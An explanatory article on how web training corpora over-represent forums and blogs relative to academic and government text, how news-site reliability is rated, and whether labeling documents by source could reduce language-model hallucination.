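# Source imbalance in web training data, and whether telling language models the source reduces hallucination

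## The argument and the background it needs

Large language models learn to write by predicting text, most of which comes from the public web. Source imbalance means that some kinds of publisher supply far more of that text than others. Researchers report that news sites, forums and blogs far outweigh universities and governments, and some suspect this is one cause of hallucination, the plausible false statements that models produce. They propose labeling each document with its source during training. The label can be just the page's web address, placed before its text.

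Web training data can include both a physiology textbook that describes the blood in veins as dark red and a forum post that claims it is blue until it meets the air. A model trained on both might later give either answer, depending on how often each claim appeared in the data, whether the question is worded more like the textbook or the forum post, and what training came afterwards. The argument for source labels is that the model would answer better if its training had marked which page was the textbook.

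### Tokens, base models and later training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*). The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, the long first stage of training, from a body of text called the pretraining corpus, which now often runs to trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but is not yet much good at answering questions or following instructions.

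Developers add those habits later. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published every stage of the work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material with a lot of mathematics, code and question-answer pairs, then a short stage on long documents. These three stages produce the base model and use over 90% of the computing. In post-training, the model imitates worked examples, learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and practises tasks with rewards for success. The argument about source labels concerns pretraining, but most people only use a model after post-training, and a difference in the base model may or may not last that long.

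### From Common Crawl to a training corpus

Few research groups can afford to crawl the web themselves, so most open corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to supply researchers with crawl data. About once a month, its crawler collects more than two billion pages. It respects robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone. It prioritizes sites partly by harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to the core of the web's network of links, not how accurate it is. The crawler also does not log in to sites, so it misses a lot of social media, as Stoltz and colleagues point out.

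Common Crawl says its archive holds more than 300 billion pages. It reported 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes uncompressed, for November 2026, the latest month. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models introduced between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

Developers don't train language models on raw web crawls. *OpenWebMath* (2023) lists three steps that processing pipelines typically share: text extraction, filtering and deduplication. These steps have changed little since, and the pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) also extracts text, filters by language and removes duplicates.

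Extraction removes a page's code, menus and other boilerplate. Common Crawl publishes extracted text files alongside the raw pages, and its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 82.68 tebibytes of compressed raw data but only 5.69 tebibytes of extracted text. Several recent teams nevertheless use the raw pages, because the extracted files keep too much menu text and other boilerplate.

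Filtering relies mostly on rules of thumb. A blocklist of web addresses removes spam and adult sites, a language detector keeps only pages in, say, English, and other rules remove pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols. Deduplication then removes copies, which are common because sites mirror and quote each other and the crawler revisits pages. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, many teams use MinHash, which compares compact fingerprints of short word sequences. FineWeb, a large corpus from the company Hugging Face, uses settings meant to catch pages that are at least 75% alike.

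Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents from 104 crawls. Filtering left 38.8 billion, and deduplication cut these to 9.7 billion, about one in 26 of the original number. After further selection, about 3.15 billion contributed to the training mix, in which web pages supply 76% of the tokens.

Four corpora built this way matter for the experiments on source labels and for their rivals. Google made C4 in 2019 by applying crude rules to the ready-made text of a single crawl. For instance, it kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark and dropped any page that contains a curly bracket, a likely sign of computer code. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi built RefinedWeb from the raw pages, using rules on length and repetition and much more thorough deduplication.

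The other two add a trained classifier that scores each page. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to reproduce the grades and ran it over the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. The pages that scored 3 or more make up FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. The instructions to Llama 3 emphasised school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

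Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, started from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, applied RefinedWeb's rules and kept the tenth of the remaining pages that their classifier ranked highest. The resulting 3.8 trillion tokens are usually called DCLM. They trained the classifier to recognize good pages by giving it examples of instructions with model answers and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

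FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects text that would suit a lesson. DCLM's selects text that resembles a helpful answer, and some of its examples of helpful answers come from a forum. Neither checks statements against the facts, so a clear, friendly page repeating the myth about blue blood could well pass both. Such filtering may still favour accurate pages if good explanations tend to be true, but someone has to measure that correlation.

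### The training loss and the missing address

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so as to make a number called the loss as small as possible. For a document with the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log P_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every position i from 1 to n, and P_θ is the probability that the model gave to the token which in fact came next, given all the tokens before it. If the model gave that token a probability near 1, the position adds almost nothing to the loss. If it gave the token one chance in a hundred, the position adds about 4.6. Training lowers the total over the whole corpus.

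The formula has no term for who published the document. A wrong prediction in the forum post adds as much to the loss as an equally wrong one in the textbook. Suppose that forty pages contain the words "the blood in your veins is", that thirty of them continue with "blue" and ten with "red", and that nothing else distinguishes them. If the model gives "blue" probability p and "red" probability 1 − p, these forty positions contribute −30 log p − 10 log(1 − p) to the loss, which is lowest at p = 30/40. The model that fits the corpus best therefore predicts "blue" three times out of four, because minimizing the loss means matching how often people write each word.

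Real pages are usually easier to tell apart. A forum post may open with a greeting and a joke, and a textbook chapter with a definition. Because the model conditions on all the preceding text, it can give different continuations in the two settings. The text can therefore indicate its source even though the loss doesn't take the source into account. The argument depends a good deal on how much a model uses these clues, because a source label helps most when the text contains few of them.

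Corpus builders can also give some documents more weight by repeating them. Ettinger and colleagues included their best web pages up to seven times, but they chose those pages by topic and a quality score. A page did not get extra repetitions just for coming from a textbook publisher.

The missing label is odd because the information is usually available. Common Crawl stores the address of each page, and corpus builders already use it. Olmo 3 blocks pages by address, and *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier open corpus, used addresses to find duplicate pages. Standard pretraining then discards the address and keeps the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) object that models "process all content as equivalent samples", whereas human readers consider where a text comes from. They give the example of Apple's Tim Cook,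 who is the subject of both serious biographies on the web and the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore".

Metadata conditioning restores the lost information by placing facts about a document before its text, so that the model predicts every token given those facts. Metadata here means high-level information, such as source or style, that is not directly observable in the document, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes it. A source label is metadata that names the document's source or type of source. In the formula, the label joins the earlier tokens to the right of the bar.

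### The five premises

The step from these facts to a cure for hallucination is longer than it looks. Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, argue that without labels a model may learn patterns from sources that are plentiful but possibly less reliable, and that labels reduce hallucination. They do not break the argument into steps. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Commentary and community text dominate the pretraining corpus, while academic and government text is scarce.
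2. The dominant text is less reliable, meaning that fewer of its factual statements are true.
3. Models absorb the errors in that text and repeat them.
4. A source label lets a model tell sources apart, so that it can keep what it learned from the forum separate from what it learned from the textbook.
5. Telling sources apart in this way lowers the rate at which the model makes false statements.

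Each of these can fail while the others hold, and the later sections test them in turn.

The first premise may be true of the web but false of a particular corpus. It may also hold when counting documents but not when counting tokens, or the reverse. In the Olmo 3 mix, academic documents from a separate crawl of PDF files are about 2% of all documents but nearly 14% of the tokens, because papers are long. The second premise is doubtful as a general rule because a source's reliability varies with the kind of claim. A forum of working programmers may be right about a programming error more often than a newspaper, and an official page may be years out of date.

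The third may not hold, because a corpus that contains a popular falsehood often contains corrections of it too, and post-training may suppress an error that the base model would have repeated. The fourth fails if the source label adds no information beyond what is already in the text, or if the label is too coarse. For example, a single domain such as blogspot.com covers many authors who have little in common.

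The fifth premise is the easiest to take for granted. A model could separate its sources perfectly and still answer falsely, either because its corpus didn't contain the fact or because the question had no label to show which kind of source to follow. Labels could also speed up training or let users steer the style of the output without making any answer more accurate, and these benefits are easy to mistake for a reduction in hallucination.

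The argument depends more on some premises than on others. Labels might still help if the first premise is false, since even a small amount of bad text could teach a falsehood that no other page contradicts. But the claim about hallucination fails if the fifth is false, even if the other four are true.

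## What crawled web text is made of

The first premise is that blogs, comment threads and other commentary and community text dominate, while academic and government text is scarce. This is roughly true of the crawled corpora that researchers have measured, but the size of the gap depends on whether one counts documents, tokens or sites. In DCLM, the corpus usually cited for the premise, the builders' choices also account for some of the gap.

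### A count of 10,000 documents

In *KoCo*, Li and colleagues labeled a random sample of 10,000 DCLM documents. They report that media and community sources with discussion or opinion content dominate, and that academic and government sources are "relatively sparse". They attribute this to "the natural composition of web-scale data".

The sample is large enough to estimate the academic share closely. If 2% of DCLM's documents were academic, about 95 in 100 samples of this size would give a figure between 1.7% and 2.3%. The labels are a bigger source of doubt than the sample size.

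Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, read each page's web address and text and wrote a short tag with three parts. The first is the source type: academic, publication, government, organization, industry, media, community, personal, codebase or other. The second is the content type, which has eleven values such as reference, news, opinion and discussion. The third is stability, or how long the information stays valid, from "ephemeral" for a stock price to "evergreen" for a theorem. More than 99.5% of DCLM documents fit this scheme, but the source and content lists both include an "other" category, which makes it easier for documents to fit.

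Li and colleagues checked the tags against those from two much larger models, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.1, on 1,000 other documents. On average, the models agreed on 81.8% of source labels, 82.6% of content labels and 75.5% of stability labels. The finding about DCLM concerns pairs of labels, such as a community source with discussion content, and both labels would match on only about 68% of documents if disagreements about source and content were independent.

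Tagging errors distort the shares of rare types most. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 documents are academic and the model also wrongly tags 2% of the other 9,700 as academic. That adds 194 false cases, which makes the academic share look almost two-thirds larger than it is. Tagging academic documents as other types would shrink the share. Errors like these can leave the order of the types unchanged, but they would make a precise ratio of forum pages to academic pages unreliable.

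People find such labels difficult too. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens from the company Essential AI, with labels for subject, page type and quality on every document. The paper measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Averaged over four kinds of label, pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54, while two large language models scored 0.81 with each other. Models may therefore share conventions that people don't, so the 82% agreement between Qwen3-4B and the larger models does not show that a human reader would sort the pages the same way.

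### Shares before and after filtering

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured what percentage of web text falls into each of 24 topics and 24 formats. They started with 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, which they had cleaned with simple rules and deduplicated but not yet filtered for quality. They used a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, to label sample pages by topic and format, then trained small classifiers on those labels and used them to label the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was confident, the format classifier matched its label 91.8% of the time.

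They also tested how quality filters change the mix. They scored every document with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers and, for each classifier, kept the top-scoring documents, about 30 billion tokens. The table gives each format's percentage of the text.

| Format | Before quality filtering | After the DCLM filter | After the FineWeb-Edu filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9 | 26.0 | 16.2 |
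| Product page | 11.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| News article | 9.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Comment section | 8.3 | 12.4 | 4.4 |
| Content listing | 7.9 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| Knowledge article | 3.6 | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| Q&A forum | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The comment section category includes discussion forums. Nonfiction writing covers essays, editorials and long reads by professional writers. Knowledge articles are neutral, encyclopedia-style pages from moderated or reputable sites.

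Before quality filtering, blogs, comment sections and Q&A forums make up 32.0% of crawled web text, about twelve times the share of academic writing. This supports the premise that sources are imbalanced. The argument for source labels is mostly about forums and textbooks, but another 19.4% of the text is product pages and content listings, such as catalogs and site maps.

The DCLM filter removes most of the shops and menus. It also raises the combined share of blogs, comments and Q&A forums to 41.0%. The share of comment sections grows by half, and that of Q&A forums more than triples. The filter is therefore one reason DCLM contains so much community text. Academic writing is still scarce after filtering, even though the filter nearly doubles its share.

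The FineWeb-Edu filter selects a very different corpus from the same crawl. Blogs, comments and Q&A forums fall to 21.8%, while academic writing and knowledge articles together rise to 24.9%. Commentary therefore far exceeds reference material in the DCLM selection but not in this one.

Filtering also changes the mix of topics. Science and technology makes up 4.1% of the text before filtering, 8.4% after the DCLM filter and 15.8% after the FineWeb-Edu filter. Entertainment makes up 8.1% before filtering, 8.8% after DCLM and 1.6% after FineWeb-Edu. Two corpora with the same share of blogs could therefore pose different risks, for example if the blogs in one were mostly film gossip and those in the other mostly medical advice.

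These figures don't fully agree with the count in *KoCo*, where media and community sources are the most common even though personal blogs have a separate category. Wettig and colleagues find that personal blogs are the largest format and that news articles are under 4% of the text after DCLM's filter. Some of the difference must come from the categories. A media company's essays, interviews and lists count as media by source type but not as news articles by format. A blog with several writers could go under either heading. Also, one count measures documents and the other tokens.

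### How DCLM's builders shaped the mix

Li and colleagues, who built DCLM, trained its filter on examples of good and bad text. Some of the good examples are Reddit questions paired with the answers that users voted highest. The rest come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and responses for training assistants. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), neither source contains much encyclopedic or book-style prose. The bad examples are random web pages.

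The classifier is also very simple. It uses words and pairs of neighboring words, so it can detect that a page is phrased like an answer but cannot follow the page's reasoning. One would therefore expect an increase in Q&A forums and comment threads.

The choice of bad examples may explain why the share of news articles fell from 9.0% to 3.9%. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) looked at pages that a classifier set up in the same way had rated as having no chance of being high quality. Many were well written and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles and other text outside the question-and-answer form as low quality, because the random web pages used as bad examples contained so much of it.

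DCLM's filter also discards much expert text, although a smaller share than of ordinary pages. Hojel and colleagues used their labels to select 235 million academic and reference pages that combine medicine with another science and that their classifier rated highly correct. When they also applied DCLM's threshold, 81.2 million remained, or about 35%. In a broader set of science and technology pages, about 34% remained, compared with a tenth of pages overall. Other corpora that reuse the DCLM classifier can be affected too, such as *GneissWeb* (2025), which uses it alongside another classifier trained on educational text.

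An earlier step may matter even more for academic and government text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists sites that the corpus's builders removed, including the preprint server arXiv, the US government site that hosts the PubMed medical database, the US patent office, Wikipedia, GitHub, Stack Exchange and Reddit. The builders considered these sites good but left them out, partly so that other developers could add curated copies later without creating duplicates.

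DCLM's builders probably adopted this blocklist with RefinedWeb's other rules, since Wettig and colleagues say that their reproduction of DCLM's process differs in leaving it out. If so, DCLM is short of academic and government text partly because its builders excluded some of the best-known sources. It would also contain no pages from Reddit, so its community text would come from other forums and comment threads. In that case, the sample in *KoCo* is good evidence about DCLM but weak evidence about the natural composition of the web.

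### Documents, tokens and sites

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ranked the websites in C4 by how much text each supplied. Google's patent search came first, and another patent site was in the top ten. The top 25 also included Wikipedia, several news organizations and the scientific publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer. The paper found that US government sites, whose addresses end in .gov, supplied "a significant portion of the text".

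Most of the apparent contradiction comes from ranking individual sites, which shows the few largest and leaves out the many small ones. In the sample that Wettig and colleagues labeled, about 18,500 web domains had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer. Blogs can therefore supply a quarter of a corpus without any single blog coming near the top 25. Similarly, patent databases and encyclopedias can be the largest single sources even when most of the text comes from elsewhere.

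A site can also supply a lot of text and still be a tiny part of a corpus. Dodge and colleagues counted almost 34 million tokens from US military sites in C4, which is the length of a few hundred books but only about 0.02% of the corpus's 156 billion tokens.

The patents in C4 show how hard it can be to name a source type. Inventors and their lawyers write them, government offices publish them, and Google hosts the copies that the crawler collects. More than a tenth came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google's site translates such patents by machine. A label that gives only the web address would treat all these patents as coming from one source.

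Counting documents instead of tokens can change the result substantially. Filtering for C4 reduced 1.1 billion English pages containing 1.4 trillion tokens to 365 million pages containing 156 billion tokens. This kept a third of the pages but only a ninth of the text, because the rules deleted individual lines as well as whole pages. The average page shrank from about 1,270 tokens to about 430.

For training, tokens are a better unit than documents, since the loss adds up over tokens. *KoCo* counts documents in its sample, so a one-line comment page and a forty-page thesis have equal weight. If academic pages in DCLM are longer than forum pages, the document count overstates the imbalance a model trains on. The effect is probably smaller in DCLM than in the Olmo 3 mix, which includes long academic PDFs, because many academic pages on the open web hold only an abstract and some forum threads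 are very long.

All of the figures above describe the English-language web. Hojel and colleagues started with 248.4 billion pages from 101 crawls, and removing duplicates left 70.5 billion. Keeping only English, with exceptions for mathematics and code, roughly halved that to 34.8 billion, and quality rules cut it to 23.6 billion. The English pages are also spread unevenly across countries. Dodge and colleagues estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of C4's pages, and that India hosted only 3.4% as many as the United States.

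### Why academic text is scarce

Besides blocklists, file formats contribute to the shortage. Scholars publish mostly in PDF, but the usual tools for building web corpora extract text from HTML, the format of ordinary web pages. If a paper is online only as a PDF, the corpus may contain just a page with its title and abstract.

Paywalls have a similar effect. Common Crawl's crawler does not log in to sites, so it gets only the part of a journal article that anyone can read, often just the abstract. Wettig and colleagues classify 0.9% of their text as "truncated", a format that includes paywalled pages. That share is a poor guide to how much scholarship is behind paywalls, because the missing text cannot be counted.

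The C4 ranking is consistent with this explanation. PLOS and Frontiers, two of the academic publishers in its top 25, offer full articles for free as ordinary web pages.

Some subjects are scarce regardless of source. Hojel and colleagues classify less than 0.5% of Common Crawl as mathematics, and several teams have built special pipelines to find more. Processing is especially likely to damage math pages because ordinary extraction tools often garble formulas.

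Many developers make up for the shortage by adding academic and reference text from outside the crawl. The Pile, an influential early corpus, included arXiv papers, medical abstracts, court opinions and patents as separate collections. The open corpora Dolma and RedPajama combine crawled pages with curated sources such as Wikipedia, and Olmo 3 adds academic PDFs. The crawled part of a training mix can therefore contain a smaller share of scholarship than the whole mix. DCLM has no such additions, which makes it a fairly extreme case. Li and colleagues trained and tested their labeled models on DCLM.

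### Publishers that shut out crawlers

The mix may also be changing because some publishers no longer let AI companies collect their pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for accuracy and political bias. The study checked each site's robots.txt file for rules against 63 crawlers associated with AI.

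Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while misinformation sites named fewer than one. The two groups looked similar among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but differed among less visited ones, so popularity does not explain the whole gap.

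For open corpora, the important crawler is Common Crawl's own, CCBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues traced the rules against it through archived copies of the files:

| Date | Reputable news sites that exclude CCBot (%) | Misinformation sites that exclude CCBot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| January 2024 | 32.8 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | 42.9 | 1.1 |
| May 2025 | 48.3 | 3.1 |

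Among the sites in the study that were online, there were about five reputable sites for every misinformation site. At the May 2025 rates, there would be fewer than three among the sites still open to CCBot. The exact ratios depend on which outlets the rating organization covers, but the ratio would fall regardless.

Robots.txt is only a request, and some sites also block crawlers by name. Reputable and misinformation sites differed less in this blocking than in their robots.txt rules. When the researchers' program identified itself as ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked it. When it used an older Anthropic crawler name, 18.0% and 10.2% did, respectively. Comparing robots.txt files alone therefore somewhat overstates how open misinformation sites are.

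Blocking was not a major cause of the imbalance in the older corpora, because their pages were collected before it was common. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and DCLM's pool contains only pages collected before 2023. Even at the first measurement, in September 2023, fewer than one in twenty reputable sites excluded CCBot. Blocking could have affected the corpus that Hojel and colleagues built more, since it draws on crawls up to September 2024, but 89 of its 101 crawls are from 2022 or earlier.

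Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data, so they could not show that blocking has made a corpus less reliable. They also studied only news and misinformation sites, not whether universities and government agencies have adopted similar rules. The effect of blocking should be strongest for recent events. Older crawls still contain newspaper articles from before the blocks, but for later events a corpus built from Common Crawl will depend more on the sites that still allow the crawler.

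## What source reliability is, and whether models can judge it

The second premise is that the blogs, forums and comment threads that dominate web corpora are less reliable than the scarce academic and government pages. This is plausible but largely unmeasured, because the organizations that rate reliability focus on news sites and mostly leave out forums. Language models can roughly distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones, but their answers often don't reflect this distinction when sources disagree.

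### A rate of true statements

A source's reliability is the share of its factual statements that are true, for a given kind of claim. For a source s and a kind of claim k,

R(s, k) = (true statements of kind k from s) / (all factual statements of kind k from s)

For example, a programmers' forum might be right about error messages 95% of the time and about medicines 60% of the time. A single score for the forum would depend on how often its users discuss each subject.

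Reliability determines how much weight a source deserves in a disagreement. Suppose a textbook is right about 98% of physiology claims and forum posts are right about 70%. The textbook and a post give different answers to a question, and one of the two is right. If their errors are independent, the odds in the textbook's favor are (0.98 × 0.30) to (0.02 × 0.70), or 21 to 1. It would take five independent posts with the same answer to outweigh the textbook, and posts copied from one original should count as a single post.

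People often judge reliability by properties that only partly indicate it. Source type is too broad, since "academic" covers both careful reviews and fraudulent papers. Content type can also mislead, since every fact in an opinion column may be true. The educational scores used to build FineWeb-Edu measure whether a page would suit a lesson, and popularity measures how many people read it. Style is especially easy to fake, because a hoaxer can copy the layout and tone of a news report.

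Even a good measure of a source's overall reliability can be misleading about individual statements. A forum's overall accuracy may be mediocre, and a label based on it would count against a correct physics answer posted there. The forum's physics section, or the member who wrote the answer, might have a much better record, but the site's domain name identifies neither.

A retracted journal article poses the opposite problem. If most of the journal's other papers are sound, one bad paper hardly changes the journal's overall reliability. If the crawler saved the article before the retraction, neither the text nor the web address shows that anything is wrong.

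An official page can mislead by leaving things out even if every sentence on it is true, and a rate of true statements does not measure these omissions. Institutions also have their own interests. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) note in *Whose Facts Win?* that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the institutional view.

The reliability of an expert's blog depends more on the subject than on the type of publisher. A virologist's blog may be better than a newspaper on viruses but worse on tax law. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Russian newspaper Pravda. A newspaper with excellent political reporters may also misreport medical studies, and a single score for the whole paper would hide this. Separate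 scores for different kinds of claim would help, but Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, say that such data are not available at scale.

### How raters score news sites

The best-known ratings come from teams of people who review news sites. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes how the company's journalists award up to 100 points on nine pass-fail criteria. Only 22 points are for not publishing significant amounts of false or egregiously misleading content. Another 53 are for responsible reporting, corrections, separating news from opinion, and honest headlines. The last 25 are for transparency about owners, advertising, editors and authors.

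A site that failed only the criterion on false content would score 78, which NewsGuard calls "Generally Credible", though in practice it would probably lose points on other criteria for the same falsehoods. An accurate site with anonymous authors and undisclosed owners also loses points, so the score doesn't measure what share of a site's statements are true.

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* bases 40% of an outlet's factual-reporting score on failed fact checks, 25% on sourcing, 25% on transparency and 10% on one-sidedness. Each uncorrected failure in the past five years adds one point, up to ten. The count isn't adjusted for how many stories an outlet publishes or for the greater scrutiny that large outlets attract.

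The site's separate credibility rating adds points for political balance, traffic and age. In the site's example, the Bangkok Post gets one point for factual reporting, two for limited bias, two for high traffic and one for age. It loses one for press restrictions in Thailand, which leaves five. Traffic therefore counts for more than factual reporting in this case.

Wikipedia's editors keep lists of "perennial sources", whose suitability as references editors have repeatedly discussed. The lists summarize those discussions, and some class each source as reliable, unreliable or without consensus. The nonprofit fact-checking organization Science Feedback merged 28 sets of ratings in *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which counts 685 domains on the English list, 183 on the French one and 1,403 on a broader international one.

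Science Feedback also calculated something closer to a rate. It added up the pages on each site that fact-checkers had flagged, giving more weight to more serious falsehoods, and divided by the site's monthly traffic. Some correction of this kind is necessary. The BBC, for example, appears in the data more than 100 times, partly because it publishes so much. But a true rate would divide by the number of factual statements on the site rather than by its traffic. The same project automatically gives the top score to every university on a well-known ranking, which assumes that academic sources are reliable without checking any of their pages.

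Raters agree fairly well about which outlets are better. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between pairs of sets from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It also combined the ratings into one score for each of 11,520 sites. The sets are not all independent, which makes the agreement less impressive. One is a list of unreliable sites drawn from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, and another merges lists that other organizations had already compiled.

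Raters can score the same outlet very differently. Common Dreams, a progressive American site, scores 0.75 out of 1 with Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 with a panel of professional fact-checkers. It is also hard to apply the same cutoff to different sets of ratings, because they use different scales and include different sites. If a score below 0.60 means low quality, 80% of the sites rated by the panel are low quality, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media.

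The combined score only ranks sources. The New York Times scores 0.86, but this does not mean that 86% of its statements are true. Lin and colleagues also warn that combining ratings cannot remove a bias that all the raters share.

Such biases are one reason the ratings are controversial. Media Bias/Fact Check says its method is still tailored mainly to American politics. Its *About This Data* lists 1,231 right-leaning and 527 left-leaning sources with low credibility. The gap could come from the outlets, the raters' judgments or the choice of which outlets to review, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

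Coverage outside English is thinner. The three Italian lists that Science Feedback used are blacklists of 53 to 233 sites, so they identify bad outlets but do not rank the rest. Some countries have more detailed ratings, such as a Czech foundation's grades for 1,244 sites.

Even for English, the ratings cover a tiny part of the web. The combined scores cover fewer than one site per thousand domains in the Common Crawl sample that Wettig and colleagues labeled. NewsGuard now reports covering more than 35,000 online sources. These include the most popular ones, but a crawled corpus takes much of its text from small sites.

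The ratings cover forums and the other community text in the second premise least. NewsGuard gives no score to platforms that mainly host users' posts. Science Feedback dropped social media links from its page-level data because a uniform score for such varied content would be "meaningless". The ratings do support the narrower claim that some news sites are much less reliable than others.

### Whether models know which sources are reliable

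A model might be able to rate the many sites that people have not rated. Researchers usually test this by comparing the model's ratings with those of experts, so any flaws in the expert ratings affect the results. The model's pretraining data may also have included published ratings, in which case its own ratings partly repeat them.

Models do well when they only have to sort outlets into reliable and unreliable. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. When the models disagreed with NewsGuard, they tended to rate right-leaning outlets as unreliable, and centrist and left-leaning ones as reliable.

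Models are worse at finer distinctions. Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate 132 news sites, and the ratings correlated at only 0.41 with the combined expert scores. The researchers chose equal numbers of sites from three levels of popularity, so a third were relatively obscure, which probably made the task harder than rating famous newspapers.

For well-known outlets, the name alone strongly affects how credible a model judges the source to be. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed screenshots of news articles to models that can read images, and changed only the name at the top of the page. For one model, they ranked eight British and American outlets by how strongly it favored "yes" over "no" when asked whether the source was credible. The ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, though with so few outlets the 95% interval is wide, from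 0.26 to 1.00. The model also overrated the Daily Mail.

The same experiment shows a danger in relying on source names. Liao and Cao wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same articles, and found that the source's name affected the model's credibility judgment about 1.8 times as much as the evidence in the article did. The model still rated suspicious articles as credible when they appeared under a trusted name.

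Models are worse at explaining their ratings than at giving them. *MEDIAREF* (2026) tested them on writing background checks, which are short reports on an outlet's credibility. Two expert annotators found the reports generally clear and relevant, but often with too little informative or verifiable detail. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, gave no examples when it wrote that one outlet took right-leaning positions. The newer GPT-5-mini did worst on relevance, informativeness and verifiability.

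*Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues, 2024) estimated the reliability of news sites without a language model, using only how the sites interact with each other on the web. The estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with journalists' scores. A corpus that keeps only the text of each page loses most of this information about reliability.

### Whether models use what they know

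Rating a source correctly is of little use if the rating doesn't affect the answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this in *The SMeL Test*. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of seven sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to Reddit, fan fiction and rambling texts with no known author. Because the subjects were fictional, a model could not answer from memory. They gave each document a web address or marked its source as unknown, and instructed the model to ignore untrustworthy sources.

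In the first task, the only document with an answer was untrustworthy, so the model should have said that it didn't know. In the second, an untrustworthy document contradicted a reliable one on a number, such as an agency's budget. In the third, the model summarized one reliable and one untrustworthy document, and another model checked whether the summary included a fact from the untrustworthy one. The table shows failure rates for documents with no known author. In its last two columns, the reliable source is the Britannica-style text.

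| Model | Answered from the untrustworthy document (%) | Failed to give the reliable answer (%) | Used the untrustworthy fact in a summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 99.7 | 2.7 | 26.8 |
| o3 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 42.2 |

No model consistently kept untrustworthy sources out of its summaries, although all of them could say which sources were better when asked separately. The last three models in the table reason at length before they answer. This helped a lot when two documents contradicted each other, but not reliably with summaries, where o3 did worse than GPT-4o.

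In one of its failures, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it would use the document only if something else supported it. Nothing did, but the summary still gave the full name of a grant program that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Real news articles were harder for the models to judge. Ahdritz and Kleiman matched 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, then added a trivial contradiction to each pair, such as two different colors for someone's shirt. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents to 28.8%. Gemini's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%, but it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so it rarely gave the unreliable site's answer. The real articles were closer to each other in style, which probably made the better source harder to recognize.

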